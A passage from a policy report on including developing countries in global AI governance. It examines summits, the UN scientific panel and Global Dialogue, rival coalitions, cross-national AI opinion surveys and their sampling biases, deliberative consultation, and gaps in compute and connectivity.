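One reason to exclude developing countries early on is that a small group of similar countries reaches agreement sooner, while each extra party brings demands that may delay or weaken the result. Adan replies that early exclusion can cause problems later, and cites two failed agreements led by major economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. In Adan's reading, both seem to have failed because they created mistrust among the countries left out. These examples are weaker than they look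 because insiders ended both agreements. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests in European cities.

Governments also argue that a small group can start and others can follow. The OECD's minimum tax on large companies began this way and later expanded to more than 130 countries. Adan cites this precedent in favour of small groups, but it supports the case against them. Kenya and Nigeria refused to join the tax deal in 2021, and two years later African governments won a vote to start separate tax negotiations at the UN. Adan convincingly explains that this happens because a small group settles the framing early and latecomers find it hard to change. If the founding text of an AI agreement treats the spread of AI mainly as a danger, a country that wants AI for its schools will see the agreement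 as conflicting with its own development.

The best argument for a small group of countries is that most of the risk comes from a few countries, so only those need to coordinate. Adan answers that capabilities spread as development becomes cheaper and knowledge leaks. A single country can also make people everywhere less safe, for example by failing to stop the publication of software that helps design biological weapons. Such software needs relatively little compute.

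This enforcement argument is stronger for some decisions than others. An official who cares only about catastrophe has good reason to bring Nigeria into talks on biological design tools, because Nigeria's cooperation may matter. The same official has much less reason to consult Nigeria about whether an American company should train its next model, because the US government could stop the training without help. Nigeria's claim to be consulted on that decision rests on the risk Nigerians would bear. Adan makes this ethical argument separately, saying that AI products have effects everywhere, so it is wrong to leave most countries out of the discussion.

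Adan adds that developing countries know about risks that others overlook, because they face some AI problems more often than rich countries do. For instance, Kenyans and Nigerians encountered Cambridge Analytica's election tools before Western voters did. Officials and researchers from these countries can also notice when a safeguard depends on a working court or a reliable identity register.

Finally, Adan warned that excluded countries might turn to rival coalitions, and pointed to China's efforts to win support in the Global South. China has since founded an AI organisation with dozens of members. Brazil and Indonesia both joined it, even though they had also attended the Bletchley summit. Inviting governments to a summit evidently does little to secure their loyalty, and they will join several groups if they can.

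A planner can reduce dilution by dividing the work. Adan accepts that close talks between great powers are sometimes appropriate. The states with frontier companies could negotiate how to verify a safety rule while a wider body decided what the rule should achieve. This only works if the wider body decides first or can send the text back.

### The AI summits

Britain convened the first AI summit, chose its subject and picked the guests. It invited 30 nations, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The series has no charter or permanent staff. The host pays for the meeting and has most control over the agenda, so the agenda changes with the host.

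India was the first country in the Global South to host the summit. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, reports over half a million visitors and delegations from more than a hundred countries and international organisations. Safety became one of seven themes, alongside others such as access to AI resources, skills and science. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration.

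South Centre credits the summit with putting the concerns of poorer countries at the centre of the discussion. That fairly describes the agenda, but the summit decided little. The declaration "takes note" of a charter, several platforms and some guiding principles, all voluntary. Frontier companies committed to improving understanding of how people use AI in practice and to strengthening testing across languages and cultures. Both commitments are useful, particularly the second, but neither restricts what the companies build. The companies can report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 began.

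CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* is more critical, finding that majority-world themes now appear in summit agendas and declarations but have not yet brought meaningful influence over decisions. Hosting gives one large developing country control of the agenda for only a year, and the next summit is in Geneva.

### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General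 proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality.

The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine abstained because the panel's Russian member helps to run a state-owned bank. Another 72 states did not vote.

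UN staff provide the secretariat but do not direct the research, and the UN cannot veto the findings. The panel chooses the topics of its briefs within a mandate that excludes military AI.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short biography of each expert, so readers can count them by nationality and place of work. In the table, Türkiye and Israel are in Asia and Russia is in Europe.

| Region | Members by nationality | Members by place of work | Share of world population |
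|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 (20%) | 3 | 19% |
| Asia | 12 (30%) | 8 | 59% |
| Europe | 12 (30%) | 11 | 9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 (10%) | 2 | 8% |
| United States and Canada | 3 (7.5%) | 9 | 5% |
| Oceania | 1 (2.5%) | 1 | 1% |
| Split or not stated | 0 | 6 | n/a |

By members' nationality, Africa's share of the seats almost exactly matches its share of the world's population. Asia's share of the seats is half its share of the population, and Europe's is more than three times its share. The limit of two members per country explains part of this, because India and China would each have about seven members if seats were proportional to population, whereas China has two and India has one.

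Only three of the eight Africans on the panel are known to work in Africa, one of them for Microsoft. Four work at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and the biography of the eighth does not give a location. Seven panel members work in the United States, though only two are American. Ressa also teaches at Columbia University in New York, and three other members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. In total, at least eleven of the 40 members have an American or American-owned employer, although the US government voted against the panel.

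The scientists who work abroad may still represent people in their home countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé, who works in Luxembourg, helped to found an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. All the members serve in a personal capacity, so none of them speaks for a government. But a researcher in Ouagadougou has to cope with power cuts and a lack of chips that a colleague at Princeton does not face. Those who choose the next panel could set a minimum number of members who work in low-income countries, as well as balancing nationalities.

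The topics the UN's scientific panel on AI studies matter as much as its membership. In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (2026) calls on the panel to map where governments discuss AI rules, who takes part and what keeps developing countries from participating effectively. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. Britain wanted it to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement, which would help a minority on the panel show when the majority had overruled it.

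### The Global Dialogue

Each year the panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the resolution that created both, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

The two co-chairs had unusual influence over the agenda. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) report that the co-chairs spent months consulting participants on how the meeting should work and what it could add to existing forums. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The discussions covered AI's opportunities, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights.

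Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the United Nations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers among those attending. The United States took little or no part. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States spoke at the Security Council against UN involvement in AI governance the day before the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025.

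Money also limited who could take part. At an event that the Global Network Initiative reported on, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and mentioned efforts to finance participation. Flights and hotels for a two-day meeting in Geneva are expensive for a small ministry, which also needs staff to read the papers beforehand.

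The Dialogue could not make binding decisions, and instead produced an 18-page summary by the co-chairs. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development if countries build capacity as well as access, the need for investment to close divides, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the view that nobody can govern AI alone. These points probably made it into the summary because hardly any government would object to them.

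The second session, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task. The co-chairs come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a state of fewer than 50,000 people. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that they must hold consultations between governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. Governments will therefore have to negotiate over wording, and stronger delegations will have more lawyers to help them do it.

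### Clubs that choose their own members

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025 and hosted the signing of its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened. Ten of the 29 founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) lists Ethiopia, Cameroon, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among the founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed two weeks later.

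This organisation has one of the most heavily Global South memberships of any AI body, but it is much less clear whether the members can outvote China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the organisation's aims and headquarters but does not mention voting rules, a budget or how members set the agenda. Governments considering joining should ask for all three in writing. Even with equal votes, members may have little influence if China pays for the secretariat and appoints its head.

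The network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, has a lot of technical expertise but few members from developing countries. The United States convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and there were none from Latin America or South Asia. Members set the technical agenda together, and each funds its own work.

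The network cannot bind anyone either, but it has more influence than that suggests. The British and American institutes have tested frontier models before release, so they have information that no delegate in Geneva has. If the members agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, companies are likely to adopt the method, and governments elsewhere will end up using it. A method developed in English may miss a model's failures in Hausa or Bengali. A country with a few good engineers could gain more from a place in this network than from giving another speech at the UN.

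Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, observes that bodies which decide their own membership give outsiders no standing. A state with something to trade can cope with this, but others have to wait and may get compute and standards only on terms they cannot set, which Schoemaker calls "dependency with better access". Schoemaker works for the UN's university and so has a stake in the UN as the universal forum, but the description fits the Chinese-led organisation and the Western clubs equally well.

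### The 118 missing countries

Advocates of wider inclusion often cite a UN finding that 118 countries belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives. The figure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, and was repeated by UN News (2025).

The advisory body checked which of the UN's 193 members had taken part in each of seven texts and processes: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The countries that had taken part in none of them were spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

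| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

The count of 118 countries that belonged to none of the seven initiatives depends on which initiatives the advisory body chose. The body left out regional agreements and everything from the UN itself, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI. The Assembly had adopted both resolutions without a vote, so counting them would have reduced the 118 to zero. The finding that only seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives is even less informative, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and no more than seven countries could have qualified. The figure of 118 is still a sound measure of exclusion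 from selective groups.

The advisory body's count of 118 countries outside every initiative on its list is now out of date. The other 75 UN members belonged to at least one in 2024, so if all 92 signatories of the New Delhi declaration are UN members, at least 17 of them must come from the 118. By the same reasoning, at least 88 of the 118 sent a delegation to the Global Dialogue. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members also endorsed an African declaration on AI in April 2025, though the advisory body would not have counted a regional text.

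More countries have therefore signed or attended something, but this does not mean that they have gained control over frontier AI. Countries can also influence an agreement without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's convention, yet by July 2025 no country from the global majority had signed it. A count of signatures would leave out those five, although they had more influence on the text than a country that signs a finished declaration. Updates to the figure should count drafting and voting separately from attendance.

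### Whether a forum without power is worth having

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, welcome the range of people at the Dialogue but doubt that talking will achieve much. The UN can bring parties together but has no authority to turn what they say into enforceable commitments. Researchers and affected communities have documented many of the harms for years, so another discussion, they argue, mostly delays action. They also object that speakers rarely identified who was responsible. Speakers worried about the concentration of power in AI but seldom examined what particular companies and governments had done, and they said little about war or domestic surveillance.

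They also criticize the agenda. They think the Dialogue treated a lack of access to AI as a gap to fill, and so avoided asking who profits when a poor country adopts a technology that may not work well there. But developing-country governments did want to discuss access, and EJIL: Talk! found that it was the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments. The disagreement is partly between governments and civil society within the same countries, and giving the government a seat does not settle it.

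Supporters of a universal forum do not claim that it has much power. According to CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, its value to many of the countries that pushed for it lies in its legitimacy. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares the Dialogue to the Internet Governance Forum, another UN meeting that cannot bind anyone but can put subjects on the global agenda. Schoemaker adds that reviews by other governments, such as the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record, have changed how states behave without any binding authority. Schoemaker also notes that the states with the least leverage defend the universal venue most strongly. This is presumably because they fare worse in other venues.

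Both sides are right about different decisions. A resolution in Geneva will not stop an American company from training a model while the US government rejects the forum, and a Dialogue with binding powers would probably lose other strong states too. But some useful measures don't require US consent. Aneja and Gupta propose that the Dialogue give governments practical tools such as rules on what developers must disclose, standards for public procurement and systems for reporting incidents. Ghana, for example, could write a model disclosure clause into its next software contract without anyone's permission. If forty countries used the same clause, a company would find it hard to refuse them all.

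They also suggest recurring, funded regional meetings with a mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities. These would lower the cost of taking part and let countries agree on positions before they face larger delegations. Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* similarly recommends that developing countries use the months before May 2027 to settle their regional priorities and build alliances, before formal negotiations begin.

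### Signs of token inclusion

Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean giving developing countries a significant role in originating an agreement, and that inviting them to sign a finished text or sit at the edge of a meeting falls short. Timing is the easiest thing to check, since a planner can compare the date of the first full draft with the date a developing country first saw it. If the full draft came first, the plan should list what those countries could still change.

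A government may also have a seat it cannot use. Schoemaker describes delegations without the expertise to follow a technical process, ministries that cannot form a position, and governments that cannot afford to send anyone. The remedy is funding that covers staff and preparation as well as travel, and that does not depend on how the country votes.

Some bodies choose one person or country to represent a whole region. Kenya could speak for itself as a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it had no authority to speak for other African countries such as Chad. With a shared seat, by contrast, the members of a group choose their own representative and can replace that person. Organisers who pick the representative will be tempted to pick someone who will agree with them.

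Token consultation is harder to spot, because the number of people consulted can be impressive. The Dialogue's co-chairs gathered suggestions from an admirably wide range of people, but Aneja and Gupta say it is unclear how, and to what extent, those suggestions will be used. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, publishes the comments on its drafts and its authors' replies. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue could do the same at little cost. The government of Togo or Barbados, for example, could then see whether its amendment had been accepted and, if not, why.

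## Finding out what people want

If Togo's government wins an amendment to an AI agreement, that does not show that the Togolese people wanted it. To find out what they want, someone has to ask them, and their answers depend heavily on who is asked, how they are asked, and what they already know about AI.

### Governments and their citizens

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Only 33 per cent of Argentines and 46 per cent of Nigerians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. More Nigerians trusted the United States (79 per cent), China (79 per cent) and the EU (72 per cent) to do so. This doesn't mean that Nigerians want American rules, but planners have little reason to assume that Nigeria's 240 million people agree with their delegate's statement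 to the UN that the country won't give in to paranoia about AI.

A delegate speaks for the current government, which may want a data centre, a loan or support in some other negotiation, and some governments never face a free election. Even a delegate who tried to represent everyone in the country would struggle, because people in the same country disagree so much. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, compared attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries. Differences between countries explained only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest was among people in the same country.

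Unlike a poll, a government can sign a treaty or pay for a clinic, and voters in a democracy can remove it. In India 89 per cent of people trusted their country to regulate AI, so its government has a better claim to speak for them than most. But people can trust a government to regulate AI without agreeing with it. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people, which suggests that the question partly measures how popular the government is.

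### What the large surveys asked

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles several surveys, including one by the polling company Ipsos and one by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) ran another for its *Human Development Report 2025*. Pew surveyed public opinion on AI again in 2026 (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). It interviewed more than 50,000 people, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

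| Survey | Sample | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | 25 countries; 28,333 adults outside the US | Feelings about AI in daily life | In the median country, 34% more concerned than excited, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
| Ipsos, 2025 | 30 countries; 23,216 adults | AI products and services | 59% see more benefits than drawbacks; 52% are nervous |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 47 countries; 48,340 people | AI at work | 58% of employees use it fairly regularly; 53% trust it |
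| UNDP, 2025 | 21 countries | Expected effects on work and development | About six in ten expect AI to help their employment |
| Pew, 2026 | 37 countries; over 50,000 people | Jobs, inequality, trust in regulators | More people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them |

Surveys about AI can reach opposite findings depending on what they ask. Pew published its pessimistic result about jobs on 17 September 2026. Five days later, the polling company Gallup reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern, also in 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Both results can be true, since a translator may enjoy using a chatbot and still expect to lose work to it.

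The Pew Research Center's question on inequality is the most useful for a plan about distribution. In every country surveyed, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, according to *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency АПН. Even in Pakistan, the most hopeful country, only 24 per cent expected the gap to narrow. In June 2026 Pew found that 51 per cent of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between countries.

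Planners also need to know what people would give up, and few polls ask. An Ipsos survey for Google did ask people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. Overall, 58 per cent chose science and medicine, but the figure was 71 per cent in Nigeria and 46 per cent in India. The wording favours the first answer because it sets medicine against "industries", and it doesn't specify whether respondents would have access to the medicine.

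### Whether poorer countries are more optimistic

Pollsters often report that people in poorer countries are more enthusiastic about AI. Google reports that its Ipsos survey found 69 per cent of people excited in both India and Mexico, compared with 33 per cent in the United States. Pew's 2025 figures for people more excited than concerned are far lower and closer together, at 16 per cent in India, 13 per cent in Mexico and 10 per cent in the United States.

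Part of the difference comes from Pew's middle option, which let people say they were equally excited and concerned. In Mexico, 47 per cent chose it and 35 per cent were mainly concerned. But even if everyone who chose the middle option had chosen excitement instead, only 63 per cent of those who answered would have been excited. The two surveys were also some months apart and probably reached different kinds of Mexicans.

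Pew did find that half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 24 per cent of Nigerians and 19 per cent of Indians. However, about a quarter of Indians and a fifth of Nigerians gave none of the three answers, while almost all Americans picked one. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question may be easy and relevant in one country but confusing in another.

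National income is also a poor predictor of worry. Only 16 per cent of South Koreans were mainly concerned, compared with 48 per cent of Brazilians. Bautista and colleagues found the highest concern in the Philippines. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* points to language and culture instead, since Canada, Australia and Britain share America's nervousness. Gault's (2026) *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

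One explanation for the gap is that people in poorer countries really have more to gain. A medical chatbot is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor than to someone in London. UNDP's results fit this, since about 70 per cent of respondents in countries with low and medium human development expected AI to make them more productive. But these are expectations, and the same people may also expect the rich to gain more.

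Another possible explanation for optimism in poorer countries is that people there have heard less criticism of AI. Awareness of AI rises steeply with national income, with a correlation of 0.81 between GDP per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about it. In India and Kenya, fewer than half had heard even a little. Yet within many countries, the people who had heard the most were the most enthusiastic. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39 per cent were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. This is some evidence against the idea that information by itself causes worry, but people who have heard a lot are often younger and better educated, and may have heard mostly advertising. Ipsos found that nervousness about AI in India rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country it surveyed, so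 Indian optimism might fade before a plan that treats it as a mandate takes effect.

The third explanation is that the optimists are easier to reach. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, over 80 per cent of Nigerian employees said they regularly used AI at work. Pew, which interviewed Nigerians face to face in the same period, found that only 17 per cent of adults had heard a lot about AI. The Melbourne survey was online, and Stanford HAI warns that its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Ipsos (2026) found that in 20 of 21 countries, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. But Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in developing countries had used generative AI during one quarter in early 2026 (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026).

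The Melbourne researchers reply that differences between countries remain after they control for age and education. But the adjustment compares educated Nigerians who are online with educated Germans who are online, so it cannot account for the opinions of farmers the survey never reached.

### How far an online sample can move a national figure

Suppose that a quarter of a country's adults live in cities and use the internet regularly, and that 70 per cent of them expect AI to do more good than harm. Among everyone else, 40 per cent do. The true national figure is:

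0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 47.5 per cent

A polling company then surveys 1,000 people online, of whom 900 are from the connected urban group. It gets:

0.90 × 70 + 0.10 × 40 = 67 per cent

Optimists make up two thirds of the poll's sample but just under half of the country. The error of 19.5 points equals the excess share of urban people in the sample (0.90 − 0.25) multiplied by the difference in optimism between urban and rural people (30 points). The same method would cause almost no error in a rich country where almost everyone is online, so online polls can show a gap in optimism between rich and poor countries even when there isn't one.

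The company can correct its figure by weighting. Each urban respondent counts as 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or 0.28 of a person, and each of the other 100 counts as 0.75 ÷ 0.10, or 7.5 people. The estimate returns to 47.5 per cent, but 100 people now account for three quarters of it. This makes the poll only as precise as a random sample of about 176 people, and its margin of error grows from about 3 points to more than 7.

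Weighting also assumes that those 100 people resemble the rural and offline majority they represent, which is unlikely, since they have joined an online panel. If 60 per cent of them are optimistic, the weighted figure is 62.5 per cent, still 15 points too high. More respondents of the same kind would not correct this. The company would have to send interviewers to villages, as Pew did in the poorer countries it surveyed, and that is expensive.

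Real surveys don't always err in this direction. In spring 2025 Pew and Ipsos both asked whether people trusted their own country or government to regulate AI.

| Country | Pew: trust it to regulate effectively | Ipsos: trust it to regulate responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 33% | 61% |
| Mexico | 50% | 67% |
| Brazil | 36% | 48% |
| South Africa | 64% | 55% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |

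Ipsos, which collects most of its answers online, describes its samples in Brazil, Mexico and South Africa as more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It found more trust than Pew in the three Latin American countries and less in the other three. Because the gap changes direction, the difference in wording can hardly explain it, but sampling alone doesn't either. Planners should therefore not adjust every poll from a poor country downwards by a standard amount, and should be wary of any conclusion that depends on a single polling company.

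### Asking people after they have had time to think

Polling Kenyans about AI regulation means asking many of them for an opinion on something they have never heard of. Deliberative methods are meant to solve this. Organisers choose a varied group, often by lottery, brief its members, give them time to question experts, and then ask what they think. The results show what people might want if they knew more, rather than what the public wants now, and they depend on who wrote the briefing.

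The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, has run a series of Global Dialogues on AI since 2024. Each round involves about 1,000 people from some 60 to 70 countries. They answer set questions, write down opinions in their own words and vote on one another's statements, so that analysts can look for proposals with support across regions, religions and age groups. This makes it harder for the organisers to impose their own framing. But participants take part online, so the sampling problem applies here too. A round also averages only about 15 people per country, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points for any one country. The results may therefore be informative about Africa as a whole, but not about a single country such as Malawi. Developers and governments can use the published data but are not obliged to.

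The project's earlier exercise with Anthropic had a clearer effect. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements on how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and found that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own list, and was about as capable in language and mathematics. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the list it used for its commercial models. This was a small change, and only Americans had a say in it.

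In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge chatbot answers and compared their judgements with its published rules for model behaviour. It changed some rules where people disagreed with them, declined other changes and gave its reasons. Readers can therefore trace what the exercise achieved, which is rare. But the company chose the topics, which concerned how a chatbot should answer, and that is a small part of any transition plan.

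The 2021 global citizens' assembly on climate change could serve as a model for one on AI. Its organisers picked 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited people there and helped them with internet access and translation. The members deliberated for 68 hours over eleven weeks and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, where governments had no duty to respond to it. This design reaches people whom online panels miss, and gives a person in Barbados the same weight as a person in India. But a country with Malawi's population would have a member in fewer than one in four such assemblies. An assembly of 100 is better at working out what a reasonable compromise might be than at representing each country.

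### Experiments behind the veil of ignorance

People tend to like a rule they know they stand to gain from, however long they deliberate. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested whether the veil of ignorance changes this in practice, in five studies with 2,508 participants in total. In one version, each participant harvested trees in an online game with three computer-controlled players. Some players had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The participant chose the rule an AI assistant would follow, either concentrating on the dense fields, which would raise the group's total harvest, or helping the worst-off player.

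Participants who did not yet know which field they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst off than those who knew. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position, even when switching would have benefited them. Attitudes to risk and political views did not adequately explain the result. The insurance argument for sharing rests on fear of losing, but these participants seem to have had another motive as well.

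This is an early result from a game with small stakes, in which the losers were computer players. No replication in a poorer country appears to have been published, which is a serious gap because planners might use the result to justify global rules. The study also offered only two options. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer let groups of students in the United States, Canada and Poland choose among four principles in the 1980s, 78 per cent of the 81 groups chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and only one chose to maximise the income of the worst off. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found in seven experiments that the veil of ignorance made people more willing to accept harm to a few in order to save many.

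Together these experiments suggest that the veil makes people more impartial but doesn't determine which impartial rule they prefer. To guide benefit sharing, a researcher could ask people in Lagos, Dhaka and Chicago to choose between a guaranteed minimum, a fixed share and helping the poorest first, without telling them which country's income they would receive. This would be cheap, and would at least test whether the preference for a minimum exists outside North America and Europe.

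### Telling consultation from influence

A company can consult thousands of people and adopt most of what they say without giving them any influence, because influence is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done anyway. About half of the ideas that Americans put forward in the Anthropic exercise overlapped with the company's existing principles, so adopting those ideas would have changed nothing. If a company publishes its intended decision before the consultation starts, outsiders can compare it with the final one.

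The options people are given also matter. If a developer asks Kenyans how its chatbot should talk about religion, they can help improve the product, but they cannot object to training a more dangerous model. A consultation on a transition plan should include questions whose answers the sponsor might dislike, such as whether people would accept slower access to new medicines in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

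Sponsors also choose which results to publicise. Google highlights its finding that 74 per cent of the public are confident in technology companies to oversee AI, a figure that suits Google. An outsider can judge such a claim only with the full questionnaire, the results for each country and an account of how the pollsters found their respondents.

The most convincing sign that participants have influence is a commitment the developer makes before the results are in. For example, a developer could promise to postpone a feature if most participants in any one region, such as West Africa, rejected it, and to let an independent body count the votes.

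## Measuring where countries start

A developer that promised West Africans a veto over a feature would first need to know how many of them use its product. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 10.1 per cent of working-age Nigerians use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). But it gives the same figure for eleven other West African countries, including Ghana and Mali. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that countries with too little data are assigned a regional average.

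Planners need a better description of where each country starts, both to see what it lacks and to check later whether a plan has narrowed the gap. The available figures are most informative about hardware and least about people who are poor, rural or offline.

### Compute, models and chips

In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, slightly more than its share of this compute. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and roughly 140 times as much of this compute per person as the rest of the world excluding China. The 10 per cent held by other countries includes the shares of Europe, Japan and the Gulf, so most of the Global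 South has even less.

These figures show where the chips are, but not who controls them. An American company's data centre in Nairobi would count as Kenyan even if no Kenyan could use it, while a Kenyan start-up that rents chips in Ireland would add nothing to Kenya's total. The figures also omit clusters that their owners keep secret.

Model development is almost as uneven. US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the great majority of countries produced none. Private firms developed 91 per cent of these models. The counts depend on a judgement about which models are notable, and a modest model that works well in Hausa may not qualify.

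The chip supply chain is even more concentrated. At three steps, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market: ASML for chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing AI chips. The three largest suppliers have over 60 per cent of the market in high-bandwidth memory, in cloud computing and in paid access to models. A buyer depends on every step, so a second supplier at one step helps little if another step still has only one. Market shares also don't measure governments' power to block sales. The Dutch government, under American pressure, does not let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

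### Electricity and connectivity

Microsoft compares what people need before they can use AI:

| Share of population | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Dividing the last row by the second shows that about 31 per cent of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and 23 per cent of its people online still used AI, use would rise from 15.4 to about 21 per cent. Matching the North's access would therefore close roughly half of the gap in AI use at most, because the people still offline are generally poorer and less educated than those already online and would probably use AI less.

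The average for the Global South hides conditions in its poorest countries. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access, and in the Central African Republic mobile data costs 26.7 per cent of an average monthly income, according to TechRound. The definitions are also generous. A household with a connection counts as having electricity even if the power fails every evening, and someone who occasionally borrows a phone may count as an internet user.

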